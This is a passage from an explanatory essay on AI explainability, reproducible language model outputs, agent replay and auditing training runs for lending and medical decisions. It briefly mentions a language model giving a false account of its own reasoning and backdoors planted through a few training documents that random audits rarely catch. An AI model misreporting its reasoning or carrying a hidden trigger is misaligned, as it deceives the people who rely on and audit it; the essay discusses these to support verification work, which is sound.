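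Treatments based on plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A hospital that picks a readable model over a more accurate one may likewise miss more disease. On this view, regulators should require trials comparing each system with standard care and allow it only for the uses tested.

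The same side has an answer to the example of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. People could learn that the model was unfit for deciding who needs urgent care by asking how hospitals had treated the patients in the data, without seeing inside the model.

The opposing argument is that a trial gives an average, while a doctor has to decide whether to follow the advice for a particular patient. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* makes this point with the pneumonia case, where the doctor deciding on admission needs to know that the low risk depends on intensive care. Patients need reasons too. If a system recommends surgery because it maximizes years of life, a patient who would rather avoid months of recovery can reasonably decline, but only if she knows what the recommendation is based on.

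Tests can also miss a weakness that an explanation exposes. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of intensive care deaths in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. Such a model could perform well in one hospital and fail where customs differ. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that even explanations that don't replicate a model's exact reasoning can help clinicians understand how it behaves, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions.

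The priest example supports giving explanations to people who validate a model, because they have time to look into a strange predictor. It doesn't show that a doctor would notice such a predictor during a shift, and the results with the biased pneumonia model suggest that she often wouldn't. A regulator should therefore require developers to investigate what their models rely on, and require explanations at the bedside only where a trial has shown that they improve decisions. In any case, the doctor should be told which patients the system was tested on, what care they received and how often the system was wrong.

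How much the system does by itself also matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments and finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) doubt that either side of the debate fully answers the concerns of the professionals who use these systems.

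### The double-standard objection

Human decision-makers can't reliably report what caused their decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, therefore worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, worrying that AI should be more transparent is a mistake. Hill rejects the argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two kinds of situations that call for holding algorithms to a higher standard.

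The second premise is the weaker one. Even if a loan officer can't say what caused her decision, a customer can ask her whether she saw last month's payment, and the officer can look again and change her mind. A scoring model can't do this. A language model can answer questions, but its account of its own reasons may be false, as one model's description of how it added 36 and 59 was.

The other reply is that a biased model can harm more people than a biased loan officer can. A loan officer who distrusts self-employed people harms those who come to her desk, and a colleague might decide differently. A model with the same bias applies it to every self-employed customer of the bank, and of any other bank that buys the model.

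Scale also makes the flaw easier to find. An auditor can run 2,000 altered applications through a model, but a loan officer would soon realize that someone was testing her. It is fair to demand more evidence about a model's behavior than about a person's, because the evidence is available and each error affects more people. This is a stronger argument for testing than for giving every customer a detailed explanation.

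### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

Górski draws a different lesson from human decision-makers. People expect a judge to state the facts and the law and connect them by argument, not to report which neurons fired during deliberation. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a result, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. Technical explanations belong to the context of discovery, but a refused borrower needs the reasons that support the decision.

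Górski thinks a bank shouldn't simply cite a credit score as the reason for its decision, just as a judge who consults an expert can't simply write that the expert decided. The bank's letter should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual terms and the reasoning that links them, including why the data it used were relevant. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee makes the decision. Górski argues that this right should include a justification.

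Babic and colleagues go further and argue that people can trust a reliable system if its decisions are justifiable, even when nobody can explain them. They compare this to an American appeals court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't try to uncover her motives. A patient placed low in the queue for a kidney should likewise hear reasons based on medical need, chances of success and fairness to others, which LIME can't provide.

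This would give many people a more useful letter, but it can leave the real cause of a decision hidden. Suppose a bank's rules allow it to refuse anyone whose debts exceed half of her yearly income. Of 1,000 such applicants, it approves 600 and refuses 400. Each refused applicant gets a letter with her debts, her income and the rule, which is a sound justification for refusing her. If the bank's model chose the 400 by postcode, none of them could learn that from her letter. An applicant who paid off part of her debts but stayed above the limit could be refused again because of her postcode.

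Babic and colleagues' examples point to this problem. To show that understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust in it, they imagine a transparent system for allocating organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. But if patients received only justifications, each driver of such a car would get respectable medical reasons for her place in the queue, and nobody would learn about the rule unless they thought to compare these drivers with other patients. Babic and colleagues also concede that an appeals court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

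A justification can replace a faithful explanation where the rules allow only one result. If a benefit goes to everyone below a fixed income, an official can redo the calculation, and it doesn't matter how the computer reached its answer. Lending and hiring leave more discretion, so the recipient needs a justification and an auditor needs to check that the stated grounds affected the decision. For fully automated decisions in the EU, a justification alone also wouldn't meet the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied".

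Górski suggests that language models could eventually write these justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with fixed rules as further support. Such letters would probably be easier to read, but they might also persuade people to accept wrong refusals, as the handwritten arguments for wrong answers misled people on the law school questions. A lender should repeat the test with the stranger's debt before using the new letter, and keep the old one if fewer people challenge the debt after reading the new one.

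## Running a model again and getting the same output

Many of the tests described so far involve running the model again. An auditor reruns old loan applications to check that the bank has handed over the right model, and the applicant whose CV scored 64 needs the original model to find out whether her career gap was why she didn't get an interview. A points table gives the same total every time, but a language model may write a different text from the same input, even when the user has turned off every random setting.

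### Random choices and seeds

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives each possible next token a score. Most serving software then adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total:

score + temperature × noise.

Suppose "Queens" has a score of 5.0 and a noise value of 0.1, while "New" has a score of 4.8 and a noise value of 0.6. At a temperature of 1, the totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the model writes "New". At a temperature of 0, the noise has no effect, so the model writes "Queens".

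The software calculates the noise from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed produces the same noise. The documentation page *Deterministic Inference* describes how users of SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, can set a seed for each request. A firm that runs its own model can therefore use a temperature above 0 and still repeat an output if the scores stay the same.

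Customers of commercial services have less control. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* offers only a "best effort" to repeat an output. The service also returns a code for the server configuration, which may change a few times a year. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that differences are not uncommon even when the seed and this code match. Developers on OpenAI's forum have since noted, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that the company marks the seed as deprecated in one interface and doesn't offer it in another. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its interface, according to its *Model deprecations*. Customers using that version couldn't comply with a rule that required a temperature of 0.

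### How other people's requests change an answer

Texts can differ even at temperature 0 because the scores vary slightly. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Language models commonly use a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits.

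In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which showed that a common explanation for the changing order is mostly wrong. The explanation was that a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models, does many additions at once and combines the results in whatever order they finish. But repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

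Outputs differ mainly because server load varies. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. When traffic changes, the batch size changes, and so does the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, even though none of their data enters her request.

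Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers made the model's calculations add numbers in the same order every time, all 1,000 texts were identical.

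The fix makes the software batch-invariant, which *CoRun* (2026) defines as giving a request the same output regardless of what else is in the batch or where the request is placed in it. Suppose the software adds 1,000 values. Normally, it might split them into four parts of 250 when it has spare processors and into fewer parts when it is busy. The batch-invariant version fixes the part size at 256, so it always makes three parts of 256 and one of 232.

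Outputs can vary for reasons other than load. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that an Nvidia H100 chip produced different texts at temperature 0 even when it processed one request at a time. The variation stopped when they disabled one component of the standard software.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

A tiny change in the scores matters only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another assigned "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs therefore chose different words. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the texts can diverge further.

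Longer answers have more chances to diverge. If rounding flips each token with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an answer of n tokens changes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With one flip per 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer changes in about 1% of runs and a 10,000-token answer in about 9.5%. Real rates can be much higher. In the Feynman trial, no single answer made up more than 7.8% of the runs, so at least 92% of pairs of runs differed. The same formula puts that rate at one flip per 400 tokens or more often.

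Most changes in wording don't affect the conclusion. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Changes can matter more when a model takes actions. In a test by Qi and colleagues, changing only the other requests in the batch led the model to send a different instruction to an outside program for two of 188 requests.

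Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On a test of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. The standard deviation of its answer length was about 9,000 tokens. On a test of 500 problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 point. A supplier and a customer could therefore get quite different scores for the same model on a short test without either making a mistake.

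Outputs differ less between setups when a model calculates with more precise numbers. On the 500 problems, over 90% of this model's answers differed between setups in the 16-bit format, but only 2.2% did in a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven decimal digits. The 32-bit format doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed.

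### The price of identical output

Thinking Machines Lab also measured how much its fix slowed a server with one GPU. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one component. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's own version, and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

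Those tests used a small model on one GPU. With larger models spread over four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its normal mode. For vLLM, another widely used serving program, deterministic mode took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. Some of the largest slowdowns occurred when requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle them, so a system with spare capacity would slow down less.

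The slowdown from making outputs repeatable may soon shrink. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps most of the fast methods but stops the software from switching between them as the batch changes. With settings tuned for each kind of traffic, it typically ran about 10% slower than normal operation.

Another way to save money is to make outputs reproducible only for the requests that matter, such as those used in decisions about people. With the usual approach, however, a single such request can slow down its entire batch. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in throughput from one request. BlockLock instead fixes the batch size and the protected request's place in the calculation. Qi and colleagues report that it cut response time by more than half compared with vLLM's deterministic mode, but it doesn't guarantee the same output at a different batch size.

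Deterministic modes also have technical limits. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and lists the supported chips and tested models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant software still depends on the chip's design. An auditor who wants an identical output therefore needs the same type of hardware as the firm, and a rule shouldn't require output to be identical on every machine.

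A firm that chooses a small model to avoid these costs may still get inconsistent outputs. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) recommends models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated financial tasks, because they gave fully consistent outputs at temperature 0 in its tests. But in tests by LMSYS, an 8-billion-parameter model in normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials. A firm should test its own model under realistic traffic rather than assume that a small model is consistent.

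### What to store for a rerun

To rerun a decision, a firm needs a record of everything that could have affected it.

| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Model | The parameter file, or the provider's exact dated version if the firm has no file |
| Input | The complete text the model received, including instructions the user never saw |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit and all other settings actually sent |
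| Seed | The seed for each request, and the state of any other random number generator |
| Software | The serving program, its version and whether its deterministic mode was on |
| Hardware | The type and number of chips |
| Retrieved documents | Their text at the time, in the order the model received them |
| Tool replies | Each request to an outside program, its details and the reply, including errors |
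| Output | The full text, and the decision that the firm's software extracted from it |

A web address or a checksum isn't enough to recover a document or tool reply. The document at an address can change, and a checksum can show that it has changed but can't restore the earlier version.

Logs can also be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that some logs recorded a temperature of 0 although the software had never sent that setting to the provider. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, and the log didn't distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. A firm should therefore test its logs by rerunning some decisions soon after making them, while it can still fix any gaps.

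A complete record contains a lot of personal data. The tool for testing AI agents described in *Chronicle* (2026) removes sensitive values before it stores anything. That is sensible for software tests, but an employer that deleted an applicant's work history from the record couldn't rerun her application. For decisions about people, it is better to encrypt the full record, restrict access to it and delete it once nobody can challenge the decision.

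### When the provider retires the model

Even a complete record is of little use to a customer who can no longer run the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. It retired the 29 September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months later. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models, and will shut down the original GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. An American lender must keep loan applications for 25 months, so it may still hold files after the model that assessed them has been retired.

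A retired model can sometimes still be rerun. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' parameters, and it kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated access to a model after shutting it down. But an employer facing a lawsuit can't count on such access unless its contract guarantees it.

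A rule about decisions that people can challenge should give the deployer two options: use a model whose parameters it can store itself, or get the provider to agree to rerun the exact version for a court or regulator until the deadline for challenges has passed. The second option also requires the provider to keep working software and suitable hardware, because the parameters alone won't reproduce an old output exactly.

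### Agents act in a changing world

Agents are harder to rerun because they take many steps and use outside programs whose outputs can change. Suppose an agent at a bank looks up a customer, checks a sanctions list and decides whether to report a payment. If an auditor reruns it six months later, the list may have new names on it, so a different decision could be correct and wouldn't show that the agent is unreliable.

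Khatchadourian distinguishes between a live rerun, in which the agent queries its tools again, and a controlled replay, in which it receives the replies recorded in the original run. The controlled replay is the better test of how the agent reached its original decision. It needs a rule for queries the agent didn't make the first time, since the record contains no replies to them. The simplest option is to stop the replay at the first such query and report the difference.

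A log can also be replayed without running the language model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. One of the recorder's replay modes reruns the agent's software with the model's recorded answers. This can show that the bank's software handled an answer correctly, but not that the model would give the same answer again.

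Even replaying an agent's recorded code without calling the model can produce different results. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, did this for 71 failed runs of an agent in a simulated set of apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original text, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the extra mismatches without the reset came from expiry times in login tokens and did not affect the final database. In one case, two replays matched on every check, but the same password reset request then stored different data in each because their random number generators were in different states.

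Auditors must also decide which parts of an agent's behavior to compare. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data problems. The model made the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case with a negative trade price, the decision was to quarantine the record in all three runs, but the model called the tool that alerts a human only in the first. An auditor who compared only decisions would have missed that difference, while one who required identical steps would have failed many runs that differed only in the order in which the model looked up the same facts.

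The number of reruns also affects the result. If an agent makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10%, the chance that k runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A supplier could make its agent look more consistent by running it fewer times, so a rule should specify the number of runs.

### What a rule can ask for

The strictest rule requires the outputs to be bitwise identical. This is unambiguous and easy to check, but for a language model it requires a deterministic mode, the same type of hardware and access to the exact model version.

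A looser rule requires the same decision in a stated share of reruns. If 59 reruns all give the same decision, an auditor can be 95% confident that the decision repeats at least 95% of the time. The rule should apply to each decision rather than to an average over all applicants. When most applicants are far from the cutoff, the average can be high even if decisions near the cutoff are almost random. An employer could run borderline applications many times and use the median score, or have a person decide.

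A third option is to store the output and let an auditor check it within a tolerance. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a way to do this. The auditor gives her own copy of the model the prompt together with the recorded answer, and the model calculates its scores for every position in a single pass. Using the original seed, she works out which token she would have chosen at each position and compares the totals of score and noise:

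margin = total for her token − total for the recorded token.

If the tokens match, the margin is 0. If her totals are 12.41 for "Queens" and 12.40 for "New", but the record contains "New", the margin is 0.01, which rounding could explain. A margin of 5 would suggest a different model, a wrong seed or an altered text. She averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold based on runs she knows to be correct.

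In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the model's parameters to 4 bits, which saves money but can reduce quality. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method was weaker when the auditor's hardware differed from the provider's. In that case, the average margin for one of the three models couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

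A score of 64 is only a token or two long, so the standard check can reveal little about it. A variant that compares compressed fingerprints of the network's internal values detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. But the provider must create the fingerprints when it runs the model, and no one can use them to prove that the provider chose the tokens honestly.

These options suit different systems:

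| System | Suitable requirement |
|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | The stored model and file give an identical score and identical reasons |
| Language model that scores applicants | The same decision in at least 95% of reruns, with a complete record |
| General chat service | Tolerance checks on a sample of outputs |
| Agent | The same decision and the same consequential actions in a stated share of controlled replays |

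Credit-scoring models can meet the strictest standard, bitwise identical output, because they produce one number without random sampling and a lender can store the model with its software. On different hardware, it is enough for the scores to match to a stated number of decimal places, as long as the decision stays the same. Requiring bitwise identical output from chat models would slow down every conversation with little benefit, because a user who gets a false answer needs a correction more than an exact copy of it.

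A model can give the same output every time and still be wrong. In the mathematics test by Xin and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter model's text never changed in SGLang's deterministic mode, but its accuracy was 93.6%, about the same as in normal mode. It gave the same wrong answers to 84 problems every time. One model in Khatchadourian's study recorded the same decision in all eight runs of all 50 compliance cases without looking up any facts.

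A deterministic mode can hide how unreliable a result is. If an applicant's CV reaches the cutoff in 18 of 50 normal runs, her result depends largely on chance. With a fixed seed and a deterministic mode, the employer could get the same refusal 50 times and mistake that consistency for certainty. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with different seeds and with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different order of the applicant's hobbies.

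## Training a model again and getting the same model

An auditor who reruns a bank's stored model can confirm that it refused an applicant. She can't tell from the rerun whether the bank trained the model on the data it declared, or whether training it again would have produced a model that approved the same applicant. Answering either question requires repeating some of the training. The repeat has to match the original exactly if she is checking what data the bank used, but to find out how much a refusal depended on chance, she varies the random choices made in training and counts the decisions that change.

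### What makes two training runs differ

Developers build chance into training on purpose. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the common sources:

- Starting values. The software draws the initial parameters at random.
- Data order. It shuffles the examples and adjusts the parameters after each small batch, so a different order leads to different adjustments.
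- Altered examples. It may flip or distort pictures at random to get more variety from the same data.
- Dropped units. It may switch off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely on a few of them.

A seed fixes these choices, but only on the same setup. An ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). Changing the number of GPUs usually changes which examples share a batch. A new software version can also change the result if it handles random numbers or sums differently.

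Even when every random choice is fixed, rounding can make training results differ, often because chips add numbers in whatever order they finish computing them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a very large Chinese language model, says this happens mainly in the backward pass, the stage that works out how to adjust each parameter, because many parts of the chip add to the same total in varying order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is mostly not the cause of differences when running a language model.

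Each adjustment feeds into the next, so the differences grow. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that networks trained on GPUs with everything else held constant had different parameters within 100 steps. Training on ordinary processors gave identical predictions every time. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility* (2024) reports that training a small network 1,000 times, with only ten passes through the data each time, produced 1,000 different sets of parameters.

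In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of hardware rounding and deliberate randomness. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Pairs of networks disagreed on 14.9% of the test images when only their random choices differed, and on 14.7% when only hardware rounding differed. Accuracy stayed close to 76.6%. A developer who fixes the seed but leaves the hardware in its normal mode therefore gains very little reproducibility.

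No technical setting can undo changes to the training data. A lender that corrects some files, deletes others and retrains a year later is training on different data.

### What identical training costs

Zhuang and colleagues also timed deterministic training, which forces the chip to do everything in a fixed order. For ten common image networks, GPU time was between 101% and 211% of normal. The worst case was 746%, for a test network with large filters on the oldest chip they tried. Deterministic training can slow down small models too. In *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), a small image model trained five times with the same seed got between 272 and 276 of 300 pictures right. In deterministic mode it got 273 right every time, but training took about 2.3 times as long.

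Deterministic training now slows large language models less than it used to. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work at ByteDance, describes such training as increasingly standard in industry. The main slowdown is in the backward pass of attention, where fixing the order of operations can cut throughput by up to 37.9%. The paper's rescheduling of the work made that pass up to 1.28 times as fast, and a whole layer of the network about 5% faster on average. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of its own deterministic software as minimal. Developers train deterministically for their own benefit, since engineers who can replay a training failure exactly are much more likely to find its cause.

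All of this makes training repeatable on the same type of machine, but an auditor with different chips needs a stronger guarantee. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that anyone can reproduce any training step exactly on Nvidia, Apple or ordinary processors. Training took 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the method ran about five times slower than standard software. Partly for that reason, the company used only a tenth as much text as was used to train OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model that scores higher on benchmarks.

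### Why nobody can demand a full retraining of the largest models

Suppose a provider trained a model on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days at $2 per GPU-hour (the figures are invented). The run would use 21.6 million GPU-hours and cost about $43 million, and a full repeat would cost the same. With the fivefold slowdown of Open-1B, the repeat would take 450 days and cost $216 million.

Few auditors could get access to the machines needed to repeat the training of a large model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a production cluster for training language models with 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, two petabytes of storage and a specialized network. Qiang and colleagues discuss training across hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The provider may also have replaced the chips it used for training by the time a dispute reaches court.

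The training data may also be gone. A provider may have to delete its copy of a newspaper's archive when its license expires. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased in certain cases, for example when they withdraw the consent on which a firm relied. A rule requiring the firm to keep its exact training data forever would conflict with this right. Article 17 has exceptions, including for data that a firm is legally required to keep and data needed for legal claims. Legislators who want training data to be preserved should therefore write an explicit duty to keep it, with an end date and restricted access, rather than expect firms to rely on a general interest in reproducibility.

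The damage from deleting training data depends on the model. A language model may be trained on a given document in only one step. If the provider deletes that document, an auditor can't repeat that step, but she can still repeat the others from stored copies of the model. A credit model made of decision trees is usually trained on every borrower's record when each tree is built, so one missing record can alter all the trees that follow.

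### Repeating only some of the training

An auditor can check a training run in pieces using hashes, which are short codes computed from files. A file's hash changes if anything in the file changes.

1. Before training, the provider records hashes of the code, the starting parameters and the data in the order of use.
2. During training, it saves checkpoints. Each contains the parameters and the other numbers the software needs to continue. With 1,001 checkpoints, the run divides into 1,000 segments.
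3. The provider hands over a hash of every checkpoint.
4. Only then does the auditor draw segments at random. If the provider knew her choice beforehand, it could prepare honest versions of those segments alone.
5. For each segment, she loads the opening checkpoint, repeats the training on the declared data, and compares her result with the hash of the next checkpoint.

Suppose the provider secretly used other data in 10 of the 1,000 segments, and the auditor repeats 50. She misses the fraud only if all 10 altered segments are among the 950 she left out. The chance of that is

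950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991 ≈ 0.60,

so she has about a 40% chance of catching at least one. More checks help a good deal, unless the provider altered only one segment.

| Segments repeated | Chance of detection, 10 altered | Chance of detection, 1 altered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 65% | 10% |
| 200 | 89% | 20% |
| 300 | 97% | 30% |

The last column matters because a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when someone enters a particular trigger. Random checks are poor at detecting one careful act of sabotage, though they work well against a provider that cut corners throughout the run. For the invented model above, repeating 50 segments would occupy the full cluster for four and a half days and cost about $2.2 million.

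Twenty auditors could split the whole run by checking 50 segments each. Gensyn designed Open-1B for this kind of audit and published its data, along with a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. At the speeds Gensyn reports, a single H100 would need roughly 15 minutes to repeat one step and more than two years to repeat them all.

Checkpoints also take up a lot of storage. A common training method keeps two extra numbers for each parameter, so at four bytes per number, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 12 terabytes per checkpoint, or 12 petabytes for 1,000 checkpoints. The provider can save far fewer and recreate the others when someone asks for them. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Verde* that with 20 checkpoints, finding a disputed step this way means repeating less than 6% of the training.

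A training run that passes every check may still have produced a bad model. The auditor learns that the provider used the declared data, and can then examine the data for bias or unlawful content.

### When the auditor's chip rounds differently

Comparing hashes works only if honest trainers get identical results, and using a different type of GPU is enough to make the results differ. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) solved this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* by having the trainer share its rounding decisions.

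The trainer calculates with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds after each layer of the network. Most differences between chips are in the extra digits, so rounding removes them. Rounding fails when a value lies almost halfway between two permitted numbers. Suppose the permitted numbers are whole numbers, the trainer's chip gets 2.5001 and the auditor's gets 2.4999. The trainer rounds to 3 and the auditor to 2, and the difference between their models then grows. To prevent this, the trainer records "up" in a log, and the auditor follows the log and also rounds to 3.

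The auditor must not copy every rounding decision, though. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both would normally round to 3. But if the auditor copied the trainer's decision to round down, she would get 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only for values far enough from a permitted number, and writes "ignore" for the rest.

Both sides then combine the hashes of their checkpoints in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until one hash is left. If the two final hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the parties compare the hashes one level down and follow the first branch that differs, repeating this until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. For 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to examine only the stretch of training just before that checkpoint.

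In tests on three types of GPU, the method produced identical models. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. For ResNet-50, the compressed logs took up 96 megabytes per step, which would come to about 7.5 terabytes over the full training of about 78,000 steps, although the auditor needed only about 25 log entries per step. A dishonest trainer could also falsify some rounding directions to steer the result. Srivastava and colleagues think this would not give the trainer enough control to plant a chosen backdoor, but they call for more research. The largest language model they tested had 117 million parameters, and they left it to later work to cover training spread over many machines.

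Verde avoids the log by making every chip add numbers in the same order. A client gives the same training job to two companies. If their results differ, a referee asks for hashes to find the first step where they differ, then the first operation within that step, such as one multiplication of two tables of numbers. The referee repeats only that operation to see who was wrong. This works only if at least one company is honest, because two companies that cheat in the same way would produce matching results. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the fixed order added 67% to training time on an A100 GPU and 374% on the smaller T4.

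Verde handled only one GPU at a time. Open-1B, from the same company, extends the approach to a cluster. Its software for identical arithmetic is proprietary, so a regulator should make sure auditors can inspect it before relying on it. The alternative, a cryptographic proof that the training was correct, needs no second trainer, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

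For most audits, it is cheaper to repeat the training segments in deterministic mode on the same type of hardware the provider used. The auditor must then control the software on those machines, because otherwise the provider is effectively checking itself.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

A verified training run can still leave an applicant's result to luck. Take two models that are each right about 900 of 1,000 loan applicants, or 90%. For decisions to approve or refuse,

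disagreements = errors of A + errors of B − 2 × errors they share.

If both models are wrong about the same 100 people, they never disagree. If they share no errors, they disagree on 200 people. If their errors are unrelated, they share about 10 errors and disagree on about 180 people. Nobody can tell which case applies from the accuracy figures alone.

To measure model multiplicity, researchers first decide which models count as equally good. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses a common definition. It starts from a reference model with a satisfactory error rate and includes every model that satisfies

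error ≤ error of the reference model + ε.

The Rashomon set contains every model whose error exceeds a reference model's error by at most ε. With ε = 0.01 and a reference error of 10%, it includes any model with an error of up to 11%. The name comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that models with similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions for up to about half of the cases. Random starting values caused most of the disagreement. This figure counts a case if any two models in the set conflict, so it is higher than the rate for a typical pair. Bordt and colleagues' two diabetes models disagreed on 6% of cases. The 15% that Zhuang and colleagues found on photographs isn't a good guide to lending, because their networks chose among 1,000 labels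 rather than between two decisions.

Chance in training affects some people's predictions more than others'. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reviews research which found that predictions vary most near the cutoff, and disproportionately for people from minority groups. Zhuang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a collection of celebrity photographs that contained fewer relevant examples of older people. Accuracy for older people varied up to 3.3 times as much between trainings as overall accuracy did.

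### Whether the refused applicant was treated arbitrarily

Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant, but an equally accurate model trained with a different random seed would approve her. The bank uses the first model only because of the seed its software drew. Her finances had no bearing on that choice, which is the basis for calling her treatment arbitrary. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research showing that people routinely see such differences as unfair.

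The bank can reasonably reply that it has to set a cutoff somewhere and that loan officers also disagree with one another. It can add that Model B's approval doesn't prove the applicant would repay, and that if the evidence about her is evenly balanced, chance may be as fair a way to decide as any.

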